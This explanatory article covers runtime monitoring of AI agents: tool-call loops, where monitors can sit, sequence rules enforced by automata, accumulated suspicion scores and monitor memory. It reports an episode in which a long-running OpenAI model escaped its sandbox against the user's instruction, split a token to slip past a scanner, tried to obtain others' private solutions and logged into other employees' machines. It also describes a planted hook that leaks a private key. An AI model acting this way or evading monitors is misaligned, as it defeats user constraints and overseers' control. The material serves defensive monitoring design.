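# Monitoring whole sequences of an AI agent's actions, with a record the agent cannot write

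## How an agent runs, and where a supervisor can watch it

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using tools in repeated cycles. The tools may search a folder, run a shell command, query a database or send an email. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) describe agents working on tasks that run for hundreds of steps without review. An agent can make mistakes. It can also follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page or file, an attack called prompt injection, because language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. Developers therefore add checks. Many of these judge each action alone, but others judge the whole sequence and need a record of the run that the agent cannot change.

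The model only produces output. An ordinary program called the harness sends the model its input, carries out the tool calls the model returns, and usually writes the log. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models, says that "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's coding agent Codex works the same way, and Bolin (2026) traces the process request by request in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

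### A summary and an email

In an invented example, an office worker types a request for an agent to read the notes in the folder "Supplier review", write a half-page summary, and email it to Maria in purchasing. The harness gives the model four tools, for listing a folder, reading a file, writing a file and sending an email.

The harness first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the four tools, and the worker's request. The model replies with a structured request for an action. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes, the request contains an identifier, a tool name, and an input object with the arguments. Here the tool is the folder listing and the argument is the folder's path. The harness parses the request, lists the folder, and adds the result to the end of the message list under the same identifier, which links the result to the request.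 It then sends the whole list to the model again, starting another cycle of input, decision, action, and result.

| Cycle | The model emits | The harness executes | What comes back | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to list "Supplier review" | A directory listing | Three file names | Time, tool, path, success |
| 2 | Three calls, one per file | Three file reads | The text of the notes | Time, tool, three paths, success |
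| 3 | A call to write a file, with the summary as argument | A file write | A confirmation | Time, tool, path, full text |
| 4 | A call to send an email, with Maria's address and the summary | A request to the mail service | "Accepted", and a message number | Time, tool, address, message number |

After cycle 4, the model outputs an ordinary message with no tool call, something like "I've sent the summary to Maria", and the loop ends. The evidence that the email was sent is the mail service's reply, not this message, which is generated text like the summary.

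The trajectory of the run is the six actions and their results, in order. The last column of the table is the record, the stored account of what the agent did. It contains less than the trajectory because this harness logs which notes the agent opened but not their contents.

The message list is not a reliable record, even though everything passes through it, because it is the model's working input and the harness edits it. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. Bolin explains that when a conversation grows past a set threshold, Codex replaces the list with a shorter one that stands for what has happened so far. A separate log avoids that problem but is often no safer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

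A monitor is a program, sometimes another language model, that reads the agent's actions and returns a verdict on them. The supervisor consists of the monitor, its memory, and the people or programs that can step in. How much information the monitor gets depends heavily on where it is placed.

### Four places to watch from

The traffic between the harness and the model gives a monitor the most context. A monitor placed there reads the worker's request, the notes, the draft and the call to the email tool, and can work out that the email belongs to the task. But the calls it reads are only proposals, and it learns whether a call ran, and what it did, only from the harness's report in the next prompt. For web search and code execution, which Anthropic runs on its own servers, the operation has usually finished before the developer's application receives even the proposed call.

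A supervisor can also watch tool calls further along, at the gateway they pass through. Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tool servers, and a proxy can sit between the harness and those servers. *Mandato* (2026) describes a design in which the agent connects to the proxy as if it were the tool server, and the real servers accept sessions only from the proxy, so the agent cannot bypass it. The proxy is a good place to judge an action such as "send this text to this address", because the call it receives includes the tool's name and arguments.

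A gateway can miss what an agent does with a general-purpose tool. If the office agent has a shell, it can write a script that reads the folder and mails the result, and the gateway carries only the call to run the script. Hempel and colleagues raise this objection to every tool-level monitor, because such monitors cover the actions an agent declares, which don't include a script's actions. Some calls also bypass the gateway because agents increasingly use direct integrations instead of MCP, as Pirch and colleagues point out. Codex has the opposite gap, since its sandbox covers its own shell tool but not tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own guardrails.

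A script acts on files and the network through the operating system. To open a file or a connection, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A monitor can trace these requests. Pirch and colleagues did this with eBPF, which lets small monitoring programs attach to kernel events. They had to work around two problems. A monitor attached to one process can miss other processes started by that process, and a tool inside a container runs under a different parent process.

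The larger weakness at this level is that the record doesn't show what an action is for. Cycle 4 appears as a connection and some outgoing bytes, and a theft would look the same. *AgentSight* (2025) points out that tracing at the application level misses actions outside the application's own process, while tracing system calls gives no context for telling a benign task from a malicious one. It therefore captures model traffic and system activity together. *AgentLoupe* (2026) links the two more closely. The kernel creates a label when a prompt passes through, and the label then follows the resources the agent touches.

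Hempel and colleagues run the agent in a small virtual machine and put the monitor on the host, where tool calls, shell commands and scripts all arrive as the same kinds of file and network operations. The check adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

The last place to watch is the outside service that the agent's action reaches, here the mail provider. The provider, which neither the agent nor the harness controls, logs the sent message with its time and address. This log is the best of the four places to check whether an email went to Maria, but it is nearly useless for checking whether the email should have gone, because it contains nothing about the folder or the worker's request.

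### Blocking an action, or reading about it later

At most of these places, a monitor can either observe an operation or hold it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes an architecture that supports both, with some adapters that report activity without holding the operation and others that intercept it. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts each system call and evaluates it before the kernel executes it, so a denied operation never takes effect. Later review can still find a pattern, restore a file or withdraw a permission, but it cannot unsend an email.

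Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give a compact description of how a blocking monitor with memory works. The monitor keeps a state *s*, which holds whatever about the run so far matters to the policy. A function Δ gives the state that would follow from a tool call *t*. The policy Π assigns each state either Allow or Block. Every call then goes through a cycle of intercept, evaluate and commit:

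1. The monitor suspends the call and computes *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), the state that would result.
2. It looks up Π(*s′*).
3. On Allow, the tool runs and *s′* becomes the current state. On Block, the tool does not run, the monitor discards *s′* and keeps *s*, and the agent receives feedback so that it can try something else.

Suppose one of the three notes is confidential, and company policy forbids an agent from emailing outsiders after it has read confidential material. In cycle 2, the call to read that note passes, and the state changes to "confidential material read". The email to Maria also passes, since she is a colleague. If the worker had named the supplier as the recipient instead, the projected state in cycle 4 would include both reading confidential material and emailing an outsider, so Π would return Block and the email would not be sent. This policy is a sequence rule, meaning that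 whether it allows an action depends on what happened before.

The scheme assumes that someone can write down Δ. This is easy for an email tool, but predicting a shell command's effects from its text is often practically impossible. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the command first, in a disposable layer over the file system. A tracer collects the command's system calls and a proxy holds its network requests before the monitor commits or discards the changes. Where the trace is ambiguous, Tether errs towards caution. For example, if a script reads one file and later writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them.

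A monitor may also need more verdicts than Allow and Block. The one that Hempel and colleagues built can release an effect, refuse it or defer it. In their example, a guide from an outside source gets a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs automatically before each commit of code. Installing a hook can be normal setup work or a way to plant malicious code, and nothing distinguishes the two when the hook is written. So the monitor defers the write, applying it to a copy that only the agent can see, and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits its code, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key. The policy refuses the transmission, and a language model or a human reviewer discards the hook based on that evidence.

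Network requests are harder to defer. A request that returns only a notice of success, like the email in cycle 4, can wait at the boundary while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. But if the agent needs the answer, as when it fetches a web page, the request must have a verdict before it is sent.

A permitted action may still fail. In *Agenra* (2026), which authorises tool calls one at a time, an admitted call that fails still uses up its quota. A record of the monitor's verdicts alone does not show which permitted calls succeeded, so the monitor should store results as well.

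If the monitor crashes or answers too late, the system can either let the operation through (fail-open) or stop it (fail-closed), and the designer has to choose which. The enforcement point in *Mandato* fails closed, and calls that need confirmation wait for a person. Failing open and reviewing later seems defensible for listing a folder, but not for sending the email, because the reviewer could then only confirm that it had been sent.

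### Anderson's three requirements

Much of this work goes back to a study for the US Air Force. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel's main worry was the malicious user, someone with legitimate access who can write and run arbitrary programs. An agent with a shell is in much the same position, whatever the cause of its misbehaviour. The recommended defence was a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism:

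- It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can make its verdicts worthless.
- It must always be invoked. A program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson compared a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, with this list. A hardware check kept user programs inside their own memory, but most of GCOS III ran with that check suspended. GCOS III itself did not qualify as the mechanism either, because it and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. Several attempts to break into it as an exercise had succeeded.

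Monitors for agents do not easily meet this standard either. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims all three properties for ARM, a gateway that checks MCP calls, but the "always invoked" property holds only where ARM is the only path to the tools. *Agenra* protects its monitor with a boundary inside a Python process, but that boundary does not isolate arbitrary Python code. In many of the open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues surveyed, tool execution, memory management and file access share one trust domain.

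Size is probably the hardest requirement to meet. No one can test a language model exhaustively, so it can't be a reference monitor in Anderson's sense. Hempel and colleagues accept this and keep the model outside the trusted part of their system, where it decides only on effects that the written policy has deferred. The trusted part can be large even without a language model. Tether's includes the host's kernel, and a modern kernel is far larger than GCOS III.

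The 1972 design also doesn't account for earlier requests. Its list states what each user may do with each file, so a repeated request gets the same answer until someone edits the list. The office agent's monitor needed a record in cycle 4 that the agent had read a confidential note in cycle 2. Once verdicts depend on such facts, the store that holds them is part of the mechanism and must also be tamper-proof. The supervisor's designer therefore has to decide what the supervisor must record and who may write to that record.

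## Rules about a sequence that no check on one action can enforce

In the office example, the monitor could stop an email to the supplier only because it had stored one fact from an earlier cycle. A short proof shows that a better check on the email itself would not have replaced that fact.

Let *A* be the set of all actions the agent can propose, arguments included, so that sending the same email to Maria and to the supplier counts as two different actions. A per-action check is a function *c* from *A* to {Allow, Block}, so it gives the same verdict on an action every time the agent proposes it. A check enforces a rule if it stops every run that breaks the rule and leaves alone every run that keeps it. If *P* is the set of actions that *c* allows, then *c* leaves a run alone exactly when every action in the run belongs to *P*. Conversely, for any set of permitted actions, there is a check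 that allows those actions and blocks all others. Per-action checks can therefore enforce rules of the form "every action belongs to a permitted set" and no others.

The rule from the office example, which forbids sending anything to outsiders after reading a confidential file, does not have this form. Let *r* be the reading and *s* the sending, and suppose some check *c* enforces the rule.

1. A run that consists of *r* alone keeps the rule, so *c* must allow *r*.
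2. A run that consists of *s* alone also keeps the rule, so *c* must allow *s*.
3. In the run *r*, *s*, the check returns the same two verdicts as before, and both actions go through.
4. That run breaks the rule, so *c* does not enforce it after all.

A check on single actions can't stop the leak without also blocking legitimate work. Blocking *s* stops the leak, but also every legitimate email to an outsider. Blocking *r* makes confidential files useless to the agent. Allowing both lets the leak through. Blocking at random doesn't help, because a check that blocks 30% of emails to outsiders stops 30% of the leaks and 30% of the harmless messages.

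A more capable judge doesn't help either if it sees only the action. A language model may recognise secrets in the text of an email, but it can't distinguish two identical emails, one sent before the reading and one after. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, ran a related test on 123 pairs of tool calls. The call and the instruction behind it were byte-for-byte identical within each pair, but one instruction came from the user and the other from text returned by a tool. A judge that sees the call alone has to guess, so it scores 50%. A judge given the source must also be capable enough to use it. When Ray supplied the source, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in about 97% of pairs, while a model with 3 billion did so in 56% and one with half a billion in 50%.

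The definition also gives a way to recognise a rule that needs memory. If some runs follow a permitted-set rule, any run made by reordering, repeating or combining their actions follows it too. If a rule can be broken this way, no per-action check can enforce it.

### An automaton with two states

One stored bit is enough for the office rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, used a close relative of it, no sending after any file read, to introduce the security automaton. This is an abstract machine that takes in a program's actions one at a time and is always in some current state. For each state, it specifies which actions it accepts and which state follows. The version for the office agent looks like this:

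| Current state | Agent reads a confidential file | Agent sends to an outsider | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing confidential read (start) | Allow, and change to "confidential read" | Allow | Allow |
| Confidential read | Allow | No transition, so stop the run | Allow |

The monitor simulates the automaton while the agent runs, and ends the run if the current state has no transition for the proposed action. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the same construction in their cycle of intercept, evaluate and commit, except that their monitor refuses the action without ending the run. Schneider also considered this variation, and found that letting a monitor notify the program instead of ending it does not allow it to enforce any additional rules.

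Schneider points out that the automaton's definition of "sending" has to include every way a program can send a message, some of which may be hidden deep in the system. For an agent with a shell, running a script that opens a network connection is one of them. The agent must also be unable to write to the variable that holds the automaton's state.

The rule is stricter than the company needs. The company wants confidential information to stay inside, but once the agent has read a confidential file, the automaton will also block a note to the supplier about parking. Schneider explains why a monitor of this kind cannot enforce the exact policy. Whether information flowed from a file into an email depends on what the email would have contained if the file had been different, and the monitor observes only the run that happened. It can instead enforce a stricter rule that prevents leaks but also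 blocks some harmless emails.

### What stopping a run can guarantee

A monitor that enforces rules by stopping runs must decide whether to stop a run based only on the actions so far. This suits rules where every violation happens at a definite step and nothing afterwards can make the run acceptable again, which computer scientists call safety properties. "No sending after reading" is one, because nothing the agent does after sending the email can undo the breach. Schneider proved that stopping runs cannot enforce any other kind of rule. Ray proves a matching result for gates that check an agent's tool calls before they run. If the gate can evaluate every condition in a rule without error, it can enforce exactly those safety properties for which its stored state is enough to tell whether the actions so far are an acceptable beginning.

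"The data is eventually deleted" is not a safety property. However long the agent has gone without deleting the data, it could still do so at the next step, so the monitor can never declare a violation. Stopping the run would only prevent the deletion. In Schneider's example, an automaton can forbid a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except delivering the service, but the seller can comply by doing nothing.

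Ray's example for agents is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A gate that allows the payment cannot take it back if no confirmation comes, and a gate that blocks it also interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have come. A monitor that can do more than allow or block does better by holding the payment until the agent issues the confirmation, but this only works for actions that can wait.

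Without such a power, the supervisor can still track the unfinished duty. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compiles written requirements on tool calls into finite automata. When a trigger creates a duty to respond, the automaton keeps the duty pending, and the verdict becomes a failure only if the session ends without the response. The monitor can therefore show an auditor that the agent neglected the duty, but it can't prevent the neglect.

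A deadline turns the duty into a safety property, because a rule such as "delete the data within 100 steps" can only be broken at a definite step. At the hundredth step, the monitor can prevent a violation by refusing every action except the deletion. However, if the agent then does nothing, the step count does not advance, and the data stays on the disk without the rule being broken.

Deadlines in clock time are harder to enforce, because stopping a program does not stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) accounts for this by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Under the paper's definition, no monitor can enforce the rule that a delivery must follow a request within three time units, because it can detect a missed deadline but not prevent it. A monitor can, however,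 enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, since it only has to watch the clock and refuse logins until the time is up.

A designer can partly enforce a duty to delete data by rewriting it as a ban, such as "no new customer files after 24 hours until the old ones are gone". Having the supervisor delete the data would be more reliable, but the supervisor would then need the power to act as well as the power to stop the agent.

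### Missing steps, totals and combinations

Sequence rules differ in what the monitor has to remember, which is often whether an earlier step took place. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe an agent that investigates a failed software deployment. Its list of permitted actions includes selecting an unreviewed build, recording a review, and routing production traffic to the selected build. Routing the traffic is acceptable once the review is recorded, but if the agent skips the review, the same action gives customers unreviewed code. Zhu and Wang prove that for some rules of this kind no fixed list of permitted actions is both safe and permissive, which is the argument about *r* and *s* in another setting.

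Zhu and Wang also built a mechanism that checks changes of plan as well as actions. They tested it on 48 cases in which the agent's plan had drifted from the approved task, each matched with a harmless counterpart. It kept the system out of every forbidden state and completed all 48 harmless cases. Because they constructed the cases themselves, the perfect score is not an estimate of how the mechanism would perform with real agents. A rival mechanism had the complete sequence of committed actions but still failed in 11 cases, because the violations depended on facts outside that sequence, such as a limit on resources or evidence that was no longer current.

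A rule can also depend on what an earlier step returned. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, gives the example of a user who asks for a refund to "the person who sent me money last week". The agent learns the recipient and the amount only when it lists the transactions. *Sapien* explains that even the tightest list of permitted tools has to include listing transactions and sending money, so it would let the agent send any sum to anyone. A rule with memory can require that the recipient and the amount both appear in the past week's transactions.

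A limit on a total is a simple example of a rule that no check on one action can enforce. Suppose an agent may transfer at most 1,000 at a time. Twenty transfers of 900 all pass, and together they move 18,000. Lowering the limit per transfer doesn't cap the total, because the agent can send more transfers. With a running total and a daily limit of 5,000, the monitor would refuse the sixth transfer, since five come to 4,500 and the next would make 5,400. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) compares a cap on each transfer, which checks only the requested amount, with a budget, which also counts the team's spending over the past 24 hours.

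The designer still has to choose what to count by. Ray's version of the rule caps the daily total sent to any one recipient, using a separate counter for each. Twenty transfers of 900 to twenty different recipients would leave every counter at 900. The rule therefore limits losses to one fraudulent payee, but it doesn't stop the agent from emptying the account by paying many recipients.

Some harm comes from a combination of different actions, with nothing to add up. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, give a military example, an agent that plans the evacuation of casualties. It makes four calls:

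- It requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft.
- It plans a route across the front line, which is lawful for a protected flight.
- It amends the cargo manifest. The structured field still reads "cargo", and only the free-text description mentions ammunition.
- It sends the aircraft across the line.

Each call is allowed on its own, but together they produce a flight that carries ammunition under a medical marking. To refuse the last call, a monitor must have stored the marking, processed the text of the description, and tracked the aircraft's location. Kekatos and colleagues combined separate monitors for location, timing and text. In their simulations, all three together stopped every attack, while any one or two of them let a substantial share through.

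That example had a written rule behind it, but often there is none. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes direct harm, where a single message realises a harmful intent and the monitor can recognise it without context, from harm where several messages realise such an intent only in combination. Nobody can list all harmful intents in advance, so nobody can write an automaton that catches them all. Checking every combination of messages is also infeasible, since 50 messages have about 10¹⁵ subsets. The monitor therefore has to interpret what the messages are for when taken together, and it will sometimes be wrong.

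### Weak signals that add up

A monitor may also have only slight grounds for suspicion at every step. In an invented example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, a monitor gives a suspicion score to each action in a 50-step run. The scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean is 0 in normal runs and 0.5 in bad runs.

A per-action check might flag any score above 3. In a normal run, each score has a 0.00135 chance of exceeding 3, so the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 steps is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)⁵⁰, or about 6.5%. In a bad run, each score has a 0.0062 chance of exceeding 3, so by the same formula the check catches about 27% of bad runs and misses nearly three quarters.

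If the monitor adds up the 50 independent scores, the sum has a standard deviation of √50, about 7.07, and a mean of 0 in normal runs and 25 in bad ones. A threshold of 10.7 is 1.51 standard deviations above the normal mean, which again gives 6.5% false alarms. Because it is also about two standard deviations below the mean of bad runs, the monitor catches about 98% of them. Memory helps this much because the gap between the two means grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows only with its square root. For scores like these, a theorem by Neyman and Pearson implies that no other test on the same 50 numbers does better.

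A sum checked only at step 50 comes too late to stop anything. If the monitor compares the running total with a threshold of 10.7 after every step, a normal run has more chances to exceed it, and false alarms rise to about 11%. Raising the threshold to 12.5 brings them back to roughly 6.5%, and the monitor still catches at least 96% of bad runs, typically about halfway through.

A bad run may also begin as a normal one. Statisticians have a standard method for this, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which Page published in 1954. *SafeDream* (2026) applies it to conversations in which someone tries, over several turns, to get a model to drop its safeguards. After turn *t* the total is

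*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ),

where Λₜ is the risk score of the turn, converted to log-odds, and κ is a baseline. The monitor raises an alarm when *G* reaches a set level. Because the total never falls below zero, a long harmless opening cannot build up credit that later hides an attack. *SafeDream* sets κ to the average for harmless conversations. For runs of hundreds of steps it should probably be somewhat higher, since random ups and downs would otherwise push the total upwards even when nothing is wrong.

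*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) argues against averaging the scores over a conversation, because more evidence should produce a higher score. It cites a precedent in security operations, where risk-based alerting adds up small anomalies to catch threats that no single anomaly would reveal.

The advantage of the sum depends on how the bad behaviour is spread out and on whether the scores are independent. Two changes to the example show how much, with the false alarm rate still at about 6.5%:

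| Bad run | Caught by flagging any score above 3 | Caught by a threshold on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Mean raised by 0.5 at every step | 27% | 98% |
| Mean raised by 4 at one step only | 85% | 17% |
| Mean raised by 0.5 at every step, correlation of 0.1 between any two scores | 24% | 48% |

When the signal is one short burst, the noise from the 49 ordinary steps hides it in the sum, and the per-action check is far better. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (2010) finds that looking at the largest value is optimal only when very few of the values carry a signal. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) shows how well that test does in the sparse case, and suggests combining it with a pooled test when the number of affected values is unknown. A monitor that combines both checks, giving each half of the allowed false alarms, catches about 95% of the runs with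 a slight rise throughout and about 80% of those with a single burst.

Correlation between scores is probably the bigger problem in practice. An unusual but legitimate task may raise every score in the run, so the sum counts the same mistake 50 times. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation of the sum from 7 to 17. The threshold must then rise to about 26 to keep false alarms at 6.5%, and leaving it at 10.7 would cause false alarms in about 27% of normal runs. *E-valuator* (2025), which tests step by step whether an agent is heading for a wrong answer, notes that an agent's scores generally depend on one another in complex ways. Thresholds should therefore come from recorded runs of the same agent rather than from a formula that assumes independence.

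### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that staff had limited access to an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models hit a restriction, they had usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying.

In one episode, the model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a submission to a public code repository. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, an environment meant to block outside access, and then published the submission.

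In the other episode, the model was working on a problem when it noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to get them from the evaluation system. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the request contained an authentication token. The model then split the token up so that the whole token never passed through the scanner at once. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

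The episode is weaker evidence for the formal limit than this suggests. OpenAI adds that the model said, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was working around the scanner. A per-action monitor that read those comments might have stopped it at that step. The check that failed looked for a pattern in a single request. Still, a record that the scanner had just blocked a similar request would have made the next one much easier to interpret.

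OpenAI paused internal access to the model, turned the observed failures into tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops. When the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

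OpenAI says it tested the monitor by replaying a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. In one missed case, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the attempt timed out before it ran. In another, the model logged in to other machines under its owner's name without good reason and tried to get into machines belonging to other employees.

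OpenAI did not publish a detection rate, a false alarm rate or the number of runs. The replayed model may not have attempted the same actions again, and the environments came from the failures that had prompted the safeguards, so the test provides little evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt less, which suggests that false alarms were common enough to matter. After restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks. The report is good evidence that a developer met this problem in real work and thought it was worth building a monitor of whole trajectories, but it is not good evidence of how well the monitor works.

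### Context carried as a label

An obvious way around the proof about *r* and *s* is to label every action with its context. The monitor then receives "send to an outsider, confidential file already read" instead of plain "send to an outsider". Because these are different actions, a permitted set can include one and leave out the other, so a check with no memory can enforce the rule.

This is correct, and many real systems work this way, but the label is the state of the automaton under another name. The memory is now in whatever writes the labels, which has to set the label to "nothing read" at the start, change it when the agent opens a confidential file, and attach the current value to every later action. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) tested this with Open Policy Agent, a widely used engine that evaluates each request by itself. The engine was sufficient for decisions about single requests.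 It could apply rules about the history of a run only when something outside supplied that history, and it could not guarantee that the history was consistent or up to date.

Peng shows how a label can be wrong even though nobody falsified it. A team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day, and two of its agents each request a transfer of 1 credit at the same moment. The application attaches the label "9 spent" to both requests. The check correctly allows each one, given its label. Both transfers go through, and the team has spent 11 credits. The same thing can happen when a transfer waits for a person's approval, because other transfers may use up the budget in the meantime.

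The remedy is to prevent any change to the total between the check and the transfer, or to check again immediately before the money moves. Either way, the component that decides whether to allow the transfer has to control the stored total or coordinate with the component that does. A label also has to come from someone other than the agent, since an agent that writes its own label can leave out the confidential file.

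## How much a supervisor must remember, and how well monitors with memory perform

Peng's team budget required storing one number, and the office rule required one bit. Other rules need much more, and a monitor that stores too little will sometimes give the wrong verdict. For a written rule, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result in automata theory, gives the exact minimum memory a monitor needs.

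### When two histories can share a memory

Two histories, *h* and *h′*, that have both kept the rule so far are equivalent if, whatever the agent does next, either both runs keep the rule or both break it. A monitor may merge two such histories, meaning that it stores the same thing for both, only if they are equivalent.

To see why, suppose the monitor merges two histories that are not equivalent. Some sequence of further actions then breaks the rule after one history but not after the other. The monitor has the same memory in both cases and receives the same further actions, so it gives the same verdicts and is wrong in one case. Merging equivalent histories causes no errors. They stay equivalent after any shared next action, so the monitor can always work out its new state from the old state and the action. The smallest sufficient memory therefore has one state for each class of equivalent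 histories, and *N* classes take log₂ *N* bits, rounded up.

Under the office rule, all histories in which the agent has read nothing confidential are equivalent, and so are all histories in which it has read at least one confidential file. The supervisor therefore needs only one bit of memory to distinguish the two classes. That bit is enough for the verdict, but an investigator can't use it to determine which file the agent read.

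A monitor can enforce the daily limit of 5,000 by keeping a running total, assuming transfers are in whole units. Totals of 3,000 and 3,001 are not equivalent, because another 2,000 in transfers keeps the first within the limit but pushes the second over it. Each total from 0 to 5,000 therefore needs its own state, so the monitor needs 5,001 states, which fit in 13 bits. It doesn't need to store the order of the transfers, or their recipients unless the limit applies to each recipient separately.

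Tracking approvals takes more memory. Suppose the agent may send a document to an outsider only after a manager has approved that particular document. With *n* documents, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of approved documents. No two sets are equivalent, because they differ in at least one document, and sending that document is allowed under only one of them. The monitor therefore needs *n* bits, since it must remember which documents were approved and not just how many.

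For 10,000 documents this comes to 1,250 bytes, which an ordinary program can store easily. It is a problem for a language model that keeps its memory as a short paragraph of prose, because a summary like "the manager approved most of the contracts" fits a huge number of histories that the rule must distinguish. If the agent can create new documents without limit, no fixed amount of memory is enough.

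A limit over the past 24 hours requires the monitor to remember more than a limit per calendar day does. If the limit is 5,000 and the agent transferred 4,500 at nine in the morning, it can transfer another 1,000 at noon the next day, but if it transferred the 4,500 at five in the afternoon, the same transfer would break the limit. The total is the same in both cases, so the monitor has to keep each transfer and its time until the transfer is 24 hours old. A calendar-day limit needs only one total that resets at midnight, but it lets the agent move 5,000 just before midnight and another 5,000 just after.

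A designer who accepts a slightly stricter rule can save memory. The monitor could keep 25 hourly subtotals and drop each one only when every transfer in it is at least 24 hours old. Some transfers would count for almost 25 hours, so the monitor would occasionally block a permitted transfer but never allow a forbidden one. At 13 bits each, the subtotals would take up about 41 bytes.

Such a calculation is impossible when no written rule describes the harm, because nobody can prove which histories are safe to merge. The designer has to guess what will matter later, and the forms of memory now in use are based on different guesses.

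### What monitors keep

A supervisor needs the least memory when it keeps a fixed state, a set of values that stays the same size however long the run gets. Flags and counters are examples, as are some statistical models. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) mentions ChainWatch, which applies a hidden Markov model to sequences of MCP tool calls. In such a model, the run is assumed to be in some stage of an attack that the monitor can't observe directly, and the monitor updates the probability of every stage after each call. ChainWatch uses six stages, so its memory could be as small as six probabilities.

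A fixed state can also come from past runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds an automaton from recorded runs and replays new ones through it, at 0.006 milliseconds per run. The automaton predicts whether the agent will fail at its task, not whether it will misbehave. The paper's main result is an F1 score of 0.904 on runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent. (F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of failures caught, and its maximum is 1.) But precision was only 1.02 times the overall failure rate, which implies that about 84% of the runs failed. A monitor that flagged every run would have scored about 0.91. A stricter threshold was more useful, catching 11.3% of failures with no false alarms.

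A window holds only the last *k* actions. That suits rules about recent actions, such as a ban on retrying a blocked request within ten steps. It fails on the office rule when more than *k* actions separate the reading from the email, which can easily happen by accident in a run of several hundred steps.

A monitor that reads the whole transcript, like the one OpenAI added in July 2026, removes the need to guess. But exact rules still need an exact check, because a language model adds up 300 transfers less reliably than a counter does.

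Running summaries are a compromise. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the run in fixed-size chunks. At each step it receives the user's original request, its own summary of the run so far and the next chunk. It then writes a new summary and scores how suspicious the agent's behaviour has been up to that point. This monitor can lose important details because it must choose what to keep before it sees what comes next. If its summary of the office run mentions that the agent read three notes but omits that one was confidential, the later email to the supplier will look harmless.

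Extract-and-evaluate postpones that decision. As *Back to Basics* (2026) explains, one model reads the complete trajectory and extracts the suspicious steps in order, and a second model judges only those steps. The first model can take the end of the run into account when choosing steps, but it still has to process the whole run, and the second model can't recover anything the first left out.

These choices differ greatly in cost. In an invented run of 400 cycles, where each cycle adds 500 tokens (the pieces of words in which language models process text), a monitor would read roughly this much:

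| Memory | What the monitor reads | Tokens over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | Each new cycle, with the stored values | 0.2 million |
| Window of 20 cycles | The last 20 cycles, at every cycle | 3.9 million |
| Whole transcript | Everything so far, at every cycle | 40.1 million |
| Running summary of 1,000 tokens | The summary and 10 new cycles, every 10 cycles | 0.24 million |
| Extract-and-evaluate, once at the end | The whole run, then the extracts | 0.2 million plus the extracts |

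Model providers can reuse earlier computation when the beginning of a text hasn't changed, so the count overstates the computation needed to reread the transcript. The counts in the last two rows are low partly because the monitor checks less often. With a summary every ten cycles, nine actions run before anyone looks at them, and a review at the end can't block any actions.

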